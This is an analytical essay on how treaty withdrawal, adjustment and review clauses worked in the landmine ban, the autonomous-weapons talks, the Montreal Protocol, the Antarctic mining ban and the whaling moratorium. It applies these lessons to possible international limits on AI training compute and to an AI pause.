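A party can leave on six months' notice if it explains its reasons, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. This rule addresses a clear case of time inconsistency, because a government that gives up mines in peacetime will most want them back when an enemy is advancing.

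### Leaving before a war

No party left the treaty in its first 26 years. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawal. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed the freedom to use new weapons. Two weeks later, Finland's government announced that it would also leave, citing similar reasons.

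| State | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty. So does Norway, which stayed in, so a Russian border didn't make leaving inevitable.

The landmine ban's rule against leaving during a war probably encouraged states to leave early. Suppose a state thinks it has an 18 percent chance of being attacked in the next ten years. Leaving would do it 3 units of harm through lost goodwill, and fighting without mines would do it 40. If it could leave as soon as it was attacked, it would wait, because the expected harm would be only about 0.5. Since it can't leave during a war, the expected harm from waiting is about 7, so it leaves now. It would stay only if it put the risk of attack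 below 7.5 percent. The example ignores the time an army needs to buy mines and train with them, which is another reason to leave early.

The survival clause in the Energy Charter Treaty gave governments a similar reason to withdraw quickly. Both treaties made late withdrawal nearly useless, so states that expected to need to leave did so early.

*Ottawa Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, notes that Ukraine has not followed the treaty during the war and announced in 2025 that it intended to withdraw, but that a withdrawal can't take effect until the fighting ends. Ukraine had therefore waited too long to leave during the war. President Zelensky signed a decree on 29 June to withdraw, but in July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, on the grounds that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances.

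Ukraine's legal argument for suspending the landmine treaty looks weak. The treaty has no suspension clause, and under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention a state can't rely on a change of circumstances that the parties foresaw. The negotiators foresaw war, since they wrote the treaty to apply during it. Ukraine also couldn't claim that Russia had breached the treaty, because Russia wasn't a party. Several parties objected to the suspension, but they had no practical way to stop it, and few governments want to punish a country for how it resists an invasion.

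### Would an escape clause have kept them in?

An escape clause that applied only after an armed attack would have given Ukraine a lawful way to suspend the ban. It would have done little for the other five, which wanted to stockpile mines before any attack. They had destroyed their old mines, as the treaty required. Finland alone had destroyed more than a million.

To keep those five states, the clause would have had to let a threatened state make and store mines in peacetime, and the state would presumably have judged the threat for itself. The ban on making and storing mines is most of what the treaty requires of a country at peace, so a party using the clause would have had few duties left beyond clearing land and helping victims. India and Pakistan could probably join such a treaty without changing much.

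The five states that left made up about 3 percent of the parties. The rest are still under a total ban, and parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. So far, the strict text seems to have worked better than a looser one that every state would have stayed in. That could change if more states leave, particularly ones with large armies.

Leaving the treaty also freed the five states from its ban on exports. Poland said in December 2025 that it planned to produce mines again and might sell some to Ukraine. The treaty's drafters might have preserved the export ban by letting a threatened state stockpile mines for its own borders, for a renewable term of a few years, while keeping its other duties in force. This exception would have weakened the rule against stockpiling, so it makes sense only if the state would otherwise leave the treaty.

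The five states must still follow some rules on mines because they remain parties to the CCW and its 1996 protocol, which are weaker than the ban they found too demanding.

A clause triggered by an attack would have a different problem in a ban on autonomous weapons. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach. A software update could probably let such drones choose their own targets. An army with these drones could obey the ban throughout peacetime and be ready to use autonomous weapons on the first day of a war. Other states would have to inspect its software to know how ready it was, and few armies would allow that.

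### Ten years of talks in Geneva

CCW parties set up an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016. At the review conference five years later, they could agree only to keep talking. Fortune (2021) reported that the American representative called this "a dream mandate". From 2024 the group had three years to formulate elements of an instrument, by consensus and without deciding whether it would be binding.

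The group finished early on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group's text describes what these weapons are, affirms that complying with international law requires human judgment and control, and restricts systems that can't comply. Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. The final text doesn't mention the design and development of weapons, or whether a system is predictable, reliable and explainable. These seem like serious losses, because a commander can't exercise much judgment over a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, and a design is usually easier to change before an army has bought thousands of copies.

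The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to keep machines from killing without human control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

Supporters of stronger rules were clearly in the majority, though the exact number depends on the question:

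- On 29 October, 163 states had supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups.
- Nearly 100 countries wanted the conference to move quickly to binding rules, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.
- By September, 76 states had expressly supported starting negotiations. Human Rights Watch counts 70 CCW parties among them, which is more than half of the 128.

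Press reports conflict on the positions of France and Germany. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists both among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, which relays the Guardian, lists them among the opponents. The Antena 3 article also reports that China and Iran were open to a new protocol.

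### What the United States and Russia opposed

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules on autonomous weapons. In a paper of 4 November, the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. Vesti's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци* (2026), relaying Newsweek, reports that the United States holds that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. The United States also argues that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate law for the states that ratify it.

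The point about speed is reasonable in general, since the CCW's mine protocol shows how slowly binding rules change. But it doesn't fit the American proposal well, because diplomats would have spent five years writing the guidelines, while the campaigners wanted a binding protocol after one year. Guidelines are easier to revise partly because no state has to follow them. A state worried about its rival's autonomous drones would gain little from guidelines that the rival can ignore without breaking any promise.

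Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of each session, and no other state backed it. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar dispute two years earlier. Several formal meetings didn't take place, and the parties never reviewed how states were carrying out the existing protocols. According to Antena 3, diplomats thought Russia had acted in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept.

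After all-night talks, the parties agreed on a mandate on 21 November. The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". States will instead "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to an Associated Press story published by WFTV. They must do so by consensus.

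*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, and that a binding protocol is still possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity.

Both descriptions are fair. The group now has a deadline, and its task is to produce an instrument rather than a list of elements. But the states that opposed binding rules in November gave up almost nothing, and they can oppose them again in 2028.

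### Consensus or a treaty of the willing

Defenders of consensus usually argue that rules on weapons achieve little without the states that have the weapons. The CCW's mine protocol binds the United States, Russia and China, none of which has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. If the choice were between a modest rule that binds the leading makers of autonomous weapons and a strict one that binds only states that don't make any, the modest rule might well protect more people.

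It is less clear why those states need a veto, since a CCW party can decline to join a protocol. Russia could have let the others write one and stayed out. Blocking the protocol mainly protects Russia from political pressure and from the possibility that a widely accepted protocol will gradually become customary law, which can bind states that never signed. Requiring consensus to adopt a text therefore gives reluctant states more protection than they need to avoid being bound without their consent.

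There is some evidence from landmines that this pressure works on states outside a ban. In 2014 the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, although it had never joined the treaty. But President Trump dropped the promise in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine. States outside a ban can change their minds faster than its members can.

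Human Rights Watch was already arguing in 2022 that supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons should leave the CCW. Common Dreams' *'Necessary and Urgent'* (2022) describes two alternatives the group suggested. States could negotiate in the UN General Assembly, as they did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, or outside the UN, as they did for mines and later cluster munitions.

Just Security warns that this could divide humanitarian law and make it harder for NATO allies to fight together. If Belgium joined a ban and the United States didn't, for example, Belgian officers might have to leave a joint operation when American commanders switched their drones to autonomous targeting. Allies already manage such differences over mines, but mines don't usually share a communications network with other battlefield systems.

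Autonomous weapons are also harder than landmines to control through a treaty that only willing states join. A country that clears its minefields makes its own farmers safer, whatever Russia does. An army that gives up autonomous drones mostly protects the people it would have attacked, and it may be at a disadvantage against an enemy that keeps them. Cautious states might still join if the ban covered only weapons that target people, leaving them free to defend themselves against missiles and drones. A limit on training compute would be harder still, because restraint by dozens of countries without large AI developers would barely slow AI development.

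States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons could take part in the CCW talks while committing now to open negotiations elsewhere, on a fixed date in 2028, if the group doesn't recommend a binding protocol. Russia and the United States would then know that a veto wouldn't stop negotiations and could only leave them out. Campaigners have been making a vaguer version of this threat since 2022, and most of the states they were addressing have just accepted two more years of talks, so the threat would be more believable if a country had already offered to host the conference.

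## The Montreal Protocol: tightening limits without a new treaty

Under the Montreal Protocol, a large enough majority can lower a limit on a chemical, and the lower limit also binds the states that voted against it. Its members therefore have less protection from being outvoted than states do in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The main threat was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap, stable gases that companies put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The protocol now has 198 parties. According to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

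### The fast route and the slow route

An adjustment changes the limits on a chemical the treaty already lists. Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the parties first make every effort to reach consensus. If they can't, they may vote as a last resort. The adjustment then needs the support of:

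- two-thirds of the parties present and voting,
- a majority of the developing countries present and voting, and
- a majority of the other parties present and voting.

An adjustment normally takes effect for every party six months after the UN sends out the decision, without ratification. If 110 developing and 40 industrialized countries vote, it needs 100 votes in total, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from industrialized ones. Twenty industrialized countries could therefore block an adjustment, but a single one could not.

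The 1987 protocol instead required the supporters of an adjustment to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the biggest users. The amendment in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990) replaced this rule with the two majorities. The parties seem never to have needed a vote on an adjustment, but the possibility of losing one gives a reluctant state a reason to bargain, as it did when the NPT came up for extension in 1995.

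Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1987 text also let a two-thirds vote add a substance, but the parties deleted that provision in 1990. They apparently accepted being outvoted on how fast to cut a chemical already covered, but wanted each state to decide for itself whether to accept controls on a new one.

The parties both adjusted and amended the protocol at their Copenhagen meeting in November 1992. The adjustments bound all parties from the following September, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The amendment entered into force in June 1994, and only for the states that had ratified it by then. Nearly all parties have since joined it, so an amendment can eventually bind almost as many states as an adjustment, but each state can stay out for years.

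The 2016 Kigali Amendment shows how long that can last. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier refrigerants because they don't harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Industrialized countries that ratify it must cut their HFC use in steps, to 90 percent of a baseline in 2019 and 15 percent in 2036. By November 2026, 176 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The 22 that had not ratified included Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine. Staying out has had few consequences for them so far, because the amendment's ban on trading HFCs with countries that haven't ratified it doesn't start until 2033.

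### From half to nothing

The CFC limits changed twice in five years. The table shows them for industrialized countries, as a share of what each consumed in 1986.

| Agreed at | Limits on CFC consumption |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

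Copenhagen allowed exceptions for uses the parties agreed were essential, such as asthma inhalers. These exceptions work as an escape clause, but the parties decide together whether a country may use it, whereas a government invoking GATT's security exception mostly decides for itself whether it qualifies. Developing countries stayed on the London timetable with ten extra years, so their limit reached zero in 2010.

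The parties must base adjustments on scientific, environmental, technical and economic assessments. Under Article 6, they review the limits at least every four years. At least a year before each review, they convene panels of experts, who report within a year. The panels give every government the same evidence at the same time, which makes it harder for any government to invent a convenient reason for a change.

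Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reports that evidence of faster ozone loss spurred the Copenhagen decisions, so the rule was partly following the science. But the trade magazine article *Copenhagen delegates advance phaseout of ozone depleters* reports that the new dates also matched plans the United States and Europe had announced earlier that year. The adjustment gave the other industrialized parties a timetable that the largest economies had already chosen. It is therefore weaker evidence that a vote can push a major power into something it doesn't want.

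### Why states accepted the risk

The 1987 text required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A country that stayed out to keep making cheap refrigerators with CFCs would have lost much of its export market. A non-party could avoid the bans only by showing that it followed the limits anyway.

Leaving was slow as well. A party can give notice only after four years under the first CFC limit, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. An original member that objected to the Copenhagen adjustments couldn't have left before the 25 percent limit began in 1994.

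In 1990 the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance. A developing country can notify the other parties that it can't meet its obligations because it received too little money or technology, and they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter. This protects it if donors don't provide the help they promised.

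Donors may now be testing that protection. Expert panels can estimate what a limit will cost, but they can't make governments pay for it. One panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to another allAfrica report. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, a little over half of the lower figure, and only $360 million of that was new money.

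Cheap substitutes probably mattered most. A government risks little by accepting future cuts to CFCs if its companies expect to sell something else. At Copenhagen the chemical industry argued that it needed hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer less, to replace CFCs in refrigeration. According to Green Left's *Montreal protocols tightened as ozone hole widens*, delegates agreed to let annual HCFC production rise from 300,000 to 800,000 tonnes for the time being. One researcher estimated that the extra HCFCs would do as much damage as the faster CFC phase-out avoided.

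### What a firm timetable did for investors

Customers will buy a substitute that costs more than CFCs only to the extent that the law makes them switch. Under the 1987 limits, makers of substitutes could count on replacing about half of industrialized countries' 1986 CFC use by 1998. The London limits raised that to all of it by 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) also records a promise to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. Investors in substitutes therefore knew the limits might change, but had good reason to think any change would help them.

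It is hard to say how much investment the protocol's timetable caused. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the protocol, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. But the company was responding to new evidence of ozone loss, and the protocol then required only a 50 percent cut. Substitutes also made tighter limits easier to accept, so investment and the timetable each influenced the other.

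Companies that invested in HCFCs were less secure, because the parties later restricted those too, but they had plenty of warning. The parties labelled HCFCs "transitional" in 1990 and in 1992 planned to phase them out by 2030. They later tightened that schedule, but under the current text industrialized countries may still use small amounts until 2030, mainly to service equipment that existed in 2020. A company that built an HCFC plant in 1993 therefore had decades to earn back its money. Spain, by contrast, began cutting its solar payments about three years after promising them for 25 years.

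### Treaty length and participation

*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) studies a related problem, hold-up between states. In its model, countries negotiate limits on pollution and also invest in green technology. Suppose the treaty can set pollution limits but can't specify investment. A country that has built a factory for substitutes can cut pollution more cheaply, so at the next negotiation the others will ask it to cut more. Countries expect this and invest less. A longer-lasting treaty reduces the problem because the next negotiation is further away.

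The less obvious result is that a country that stays out may deprive everyone of a long agreement, because large coalitions commit to long agreements and smaller ones don't. Suppose ten countries are considering a treaty, and each would gain 10 from a long one that included them all. If nine would sign a long treaty anyway, the tenth could stay out and gain 12, because it would get the cleaner air without paying for it. But if the nine would sign only a short treaty while they waited for the tenth, it would gain only 8 by staying out, so it would do better to join.

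A more complete treaty can attract fewer members. If it also set each country's investment, there would be no hold-up, and the nine would lose nothing by signing a long treaty at once. The tenth country would know this and stay out. Battaglini and Harstad find that most countries free ride in that case.

The Montreal Protocol fits this model only partly. It has no end date, but the parties reopen its limits every few years, which should bring back the hold-up problem. Two details of the text probably reduced that problem. Industrialized countries all faced the same percentage cuts, so the parties couldn't easily demand more from the countries that had invested most. The parties also measured the cuts against 1986 levels, so a country that gave up CFCs early didn't shrink its later allowance.

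Governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016, but most developing countries' baselines depend partly on their HFC use in 2020–2022, and some countries' on 2024–2026. This rewards them for using more HFCs in those years. An AI treaty that set each state's compute limit as a share of its future capacity would similarly encourage states to rush to build more.

Battaglini and Harstad (2020) argue in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* that politicians facing re-election tend to sign overly ambitious treaties that might not be fully carried out, and to rely too much on technology, rather than sanctions, to make compliance credible. The ozone negotiators could rely on technology, but they also wrote trade bans into the protocol.

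### Would it work for training compute?

The ozone limits are easier to adjust than a training compute threshold would be, because they rest on an agreed measure of harm. The protocol gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, with CFC-11 set at 1. A tonne of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as 10 tonnes of CFC-11, and a tonne of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, counts as 0.055 tonnes. The parties can revise these values by adjustment. In 1995 they lowered the value for the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 (Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

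AI has no such scale. Training compute measures how much computation went into a model, not how much harm the model could do. Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in how well they write malware, and nobody has an accepted way to weigh that against help with a biological weapon. An expert panel could still usefully report what models can do, but governments would have to use their judgment to turn its findings into a FLOP limit. A state that wanted a higher limit for competitive reasons could then more easily present its position as a scientific disagreement.

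Scientists can also check compliance with the protocol's limits by sampling the air. KT Press reports a gap between governments' declared emissions of one gas, HFC-23, and the emissions suggested by atmospheric monitoring. The gap reflects badly on the protocol, but monitoring did reveal it. Regulators could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

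A majority could also use the procedure to loosen a limit. The drafters partly anticipated this in 1987. The original text, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1988), let the parties cancel the planned 50 percent cut only by a two-thirds vote representing two-thirds of consumption. An ordinary adjustment needed a two-thirds vote representing half. The parties dropped the special rule when they replaced that cut in 1990, and the same voting rule now applies to tightening and loosening. They have loosened a limit slightly at least once, in 2018, when they widened the list of permitted uses for the last HCFCs to include making rocket engines and treating burns.

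Ozone limits have mostly become stricter because scientific findings were worrying and new substitutes kept becoming available. In an AI race, the pressure would be to loosen limits. A company that can't train a larger model may have no substitute that earns as much, and each government would worry about what its rival could do with more compute. An AI treaty should therefore make loosening harder than tightening, as the 1987 protocol did for its 50 percent cut.

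The Montreal voting rule would also work differently with so few leading developers. Suppose an AI treaty required a majority of the leading AI states and a majority of everyone else. If the first group were only the United States and China, a majority would mean both of them, so each would have a veto. Neither could loosen the limit without the other's consent, but either could also block the rest of the world from tightening it. Without the veto, whichever state was ahead could gather enough votes to lower the limit and freeze its lead. China would have reason to fear this from an American-led majority even if that majority cited an expert panel for every vote. If a technical body decided instead, states would argue over who appoints its members.

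## The Antarctic mining ban and the whaling moratorium: conditions for lifting a prohibition

The parties to the Montreal Protocol don't expect to allow CFCs again, because substitutes do the same job. Governments that agreed to pause the training of more powerful AI models would mostly expect the pause to end once researchers could make such models safe, and they would need a way to decide when that had happened. A 1991 treaty that bans mining in Antarctica and a 1982 decision that bans commercial whaling both include terms for lifting the ban. Governments have lifted neither, although three countries still hunt whales commercially.

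### How the mining ban could end

In 1988 governments finished negotiating an agreement to allow carefully regulated mining in Antarctica. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* explains that Australia and France decided not to bring it into force and pushed for broader environmental protection instead. This led to the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually called the Madrid Protocol, which took effect on 14 January 1998. Article 7 prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research, and Article 24 forbids reservations, as the landmine ban does.

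The consultative parties, the countries that can vote on how to manage Antarctica, hold most of the power to lift the ban. There were 26 of them in 1991 and 29 by 2016. Under Article 25, they can amend the Protocol at any time if they all agree and all ratify the change. Until January 2048 this is the only way to lift the ban, so any one of them can keep it in place.

From then on, any consultative party can ask for a review conference. Suppose one does, and the conference meets in 2049:

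- The conference can adopt a change by a majority of all the Protocol's parties, provided that majority includes three-quarters of the original 26 consultative parties, which means at least 20 of them.
- A proposal to change the mining ban must include a binding legal regime for mining, with an agreed way to decide whether a particular project is acceptable. The regime must also protect the interests of states that claim Antarctic territory and of those that reject the claims.
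- The change takes effect once three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including every one of the original 26.
- The ban continues until the mining regime is in force.
- If the change still hasn't taken effect three years after the conference adopted it, in 2052, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol. It would be free of the ban two years later, in 2054.

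Each of the original 26 consultative parties therefore keeps a veto after 2048. The three newer ones lose theirs under this route, because 26 out of 29 is more than three-quarters.

The United States demanded the right to leave because an earlier draft, from April 1991, required every consultative party to agree to any change, and it wanted a way around a permanent veto. The right to leave weakens the veto. Suppose a country that opposes mining counts regulated mining as a harm of 4, and unregulated mining by a state that has left the Protocol as a harm of 10. Refusing to ratify might prevent mining altogether, but it might also drive another state out. If the country thinks the chance of that is above 40 percent, it should ratify.

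A single state can't use this exit by itself, though. It can leave only after a conference has adopted a change, which requires the support of at least 20 of the original 26 states. The Protocol has no other withdrawal clause, whereas an NPT member can judge for itself when to leave.

### The ban doesn't expire in 2048

The Antarctic mining ban has no end date. In 2048 it becomes possible to request a review conference, but if nobody requests one, or if the conference fails, the ban stays. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* describes the idea of a 50-year ban as a common misconception.

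The consultative parties have tried to correct the mistaken belief that the ban expires in 2048. In 2016 they unanimously adopted a US-proposed resolution reaffirming the ban, partly in response to inaccurate media reports of an expiry date (MercoPress 2016). They reaffirmed it again in Helsinki in 2023, and the US embassy later told Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news site, that it "does not expire in 2048 or any other year". Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* accepts this but fairly criticises officials for celebrating the ban without mentioning that it could still give way under pressure, since the parties have a right to leave.

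The same confusion could do more damage to an AI pause, because companies that expected it to lapse might prepare to race. The drafters of a pause should say explicitly that it continues if a review ends without agreement.

Nobody has tested Article 25 yet, and few companies would have wanted to mine under kilometres of ice even without the ban. The whaling moratorium stopped an existing industry, so the dispute over its terms started almost immediately.

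### A pause with a deadline for review

Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the 20th century, including nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Governments created the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1946 to regulate the industry. The IWC sets catch limits in a Schedule attached to its founding convention. Each member has one vote, and under the IWC's *The Convention*, changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

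A Schedule change binds members without ratification, like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, but a member can opt out by objecting within 90 days. An objection also gives other members more time to object. In 1951, for example, an Australian objection delayed a rule on sperm whales by about three months, as the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention* records.

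In 1982 the IWC voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The text, quoted by the California Coastal Commission (2010), committed the IWC to a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest", after which it would "consider modification" of the ban. It didn't promise to lift the ban, and the zero limits have no end date, so they continue unless a three-quarters majority votes to change them.

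The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* calls the decision a pause, made for reasons that include scientists' lack of the information needed to set safe limits and members' disagreement about whether whaling was acceptable at all. More research could help only with the lack of information.

The Commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a way to calculate safe catch limits from imperfect data. The Commission accepted it, but had also agreed that an inspection scheme must be in place before commercial whaling resumed. The requirement was sensible because Soviet whalers had for decades killed far more whales than their government reported.

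Talks on inspections began in 1994. Members argued over how many international observers should watch the hunt, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the Commission's chair proposed a compromise under which the moratorium would end on a set date, but whalers would have to stay in national waters for perhaps the first five years. Some members objected to any link between agreeing on inspections and lifting the ban. A Japanese proposal the next year got 23 votes in favour and 29 against. In 2006 the negotiators reported an impasse, and the Commission planned no more formal work on the scheme. A later working group (International Whaling Commission, 2010) had until 2010 to find a package everyone could accept, and it also failed.

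The default catch limit is zero unless three-quarters of the votes support another limit, so a minority of the Commission's members can keep whaling banned and can also end whaling that most members want to allow. For example, Indigenous peoples in Alaska and the Russian Far East hunt bowhead whales under limits that the Commission has to renew every few years. In May 2002, 32 members voted to renew them and 11 voted against, one vote short of three-quarters. The scientists had agreed that the whales could sustain the hunt, but some opponents wanted a quota for Japanese coastal villages as well. Members approved the bowhead limits by consensus that October.

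The three-quarters rule can also stop members from extending protection. In October 2026 a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

### Norway, Iceland and Japan

Norway objected to the moratorium within the 90 days, so the zero limits never bound it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. In a 1998 resolution the Commission complained that Norway had raised its quota again, but could do little more. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, has counted more than 11,800 minke whales killed under the objection.

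Iceland hadn't objected, so the ban bound it until it left the Commission in 1992. It later tried to rejoin with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium. Members refused by 25 votes to 20 in May 2002, as Just Food reported, but accepted Iceland by 19 to 18 that October, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting*. By leaving and rejoining, Iceland got much the same exemption that an objection would have given it.

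Iceland's reservation set its own condition for resuming commercial whaling. The government promised not to allow it before 2006, or after that while the inspection talks were making progress. Iceland itself would judge whether they were. The talks stalled in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that October.

Iceland's whaling may not continue much longer. The country cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because demand was weak. The Straits Times' *Iceland kills first whales since 2023, resuming commercial hunt* (2026) reported in June that the government planned to introduce a bill to ban whaling in the autumn. By October, the government was promising a bill for the following spring.

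Japan objected to the moratorium in 1982 but withdrew its objection a few years later, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then hunted whales under a clause in the convention that lets governments issue permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify. The Government of Japan called the judgment disappointing in *International Court of Justice (Australia v. Japan)* (2014).

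At the Commission's September 2018 meeting, Japan proposed creating a committee on sustainable whaling and allowing a simple majority to change the rules. Gazeta's *Proposta que abria espaço pra liberação da caça de baleias é barrada* reports that members voted the proposal down. Japan announced in December that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. In its announcement, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) complained that the Commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, although it was required to do so by 1990.

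Japan had other motives too. Leaving the IWC let the government stop paying for Antarctic whaling while still looking tough, according to experts quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Japan to resume commercial whaling after pulling out of IWC*.

After leaving the Commission, Japan ended its Antarctic hunt and now whales only in its own waters, using the Commission's method to calculate its catch limits. In the *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), it said it would catch only minke, Bryde's and sei whales. But the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs* lists catch limits for fin whales from 2024, and other countries could no longer vote to stop this expansion. In 2025, whalers took 88 minke whales out of a quota of 144, according to Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido*.

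### Broken promise or successful ban

In Japan's view, members turned a temporary pause into a permanent ban, contrary to the moratorium's terms. This view has considerable merit. The scientists had produced a method for setting safe limits, and even the marine biologist Sidney Holt, a critic of the whaling industry, wrote in *Dealing in Whales* that members had failed to use it "for essentially political reasons". Governments that opposed whaling on principle could spend years discussing observers and DNA registers without intending to accept the result.

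Still, the 1982 text required the Commission only to assess the ban and consider changing it. Japan had expected more than the text guaranteed.

On the other reading, the ban protected whales because it was hard to lift. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, says the ban saved several species of great whale from extinction. The group counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2024, a little over 1,100 a year and less than 2 percent of the annual catch in the 1960s. The moratorium doesn't explain the whole decline in catches, since by 1982 there were far fewer whales left to catch and the Commission had already closed some hunts. But the earlier system of adjustable catch limits had failed to prevent the collapse of whale populations. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the moratorium "no longer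 necessary". If a simple majority had been enough to lift the ban, it might well have ended that year.

Both readings seem largely right. The whales benefited from a bargain that the anti-whaling countries had little intention of completing. One drawback is that the next country asked to accept a temporary ban has reason to doubt that it will be temporary. A government that is behind in AI might welcome a longer ban, but one that is ahead would probably demand a firm end date.

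One vote per member also gives both sides a reason to recruit countries with little at stake. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially, but in 2022, 2024 and 2026 it submitted resolutions that could have led to renewed whaling. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Petition calls on Antigua and Barbuda to support a ban* (2026) reports that observers attribute this mainly to its relations with countries such as Japan, which give it aid. The latest resolution failed when Grenada withdrew it on the last day of the meeting (*International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). On the other side, landlocked Luxembourg, which has no whalers, is a member and supports more protection. In an AI treaty with equal votes, dozens of countries without a large AI developer could decide when the pause ended, and the leading developers' governments would have a strong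 reason to buy their support.

### Who decides when an AI pause ends

If the parties to an AI pause can't agree whether it is still necessary, their disagreement will harm someone. Suppose keeping an unnecessary pause for five more years would do the world 10 units of harm, mostly by delaying medicines and other benefits, and lifting a necessary one would do 100. The pause should then continue unless the chance that it is unnecessary is above about 91 percent. This is a good argument for making continuation the default, as both older bans do.

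The calculation assumes, however, that the parties stay. Other countries kept the whaling moratorium after Norway objected and Japan left, and most whales were still better off. An AI pause would probably not survive if the government of a leading developer left, because its rivals would resume training too. The treaty would therefore have to rule out reservations, as the Madrid Protocol does, and also objections. The United States and China will accept such a strict pause only if they believe it can end.

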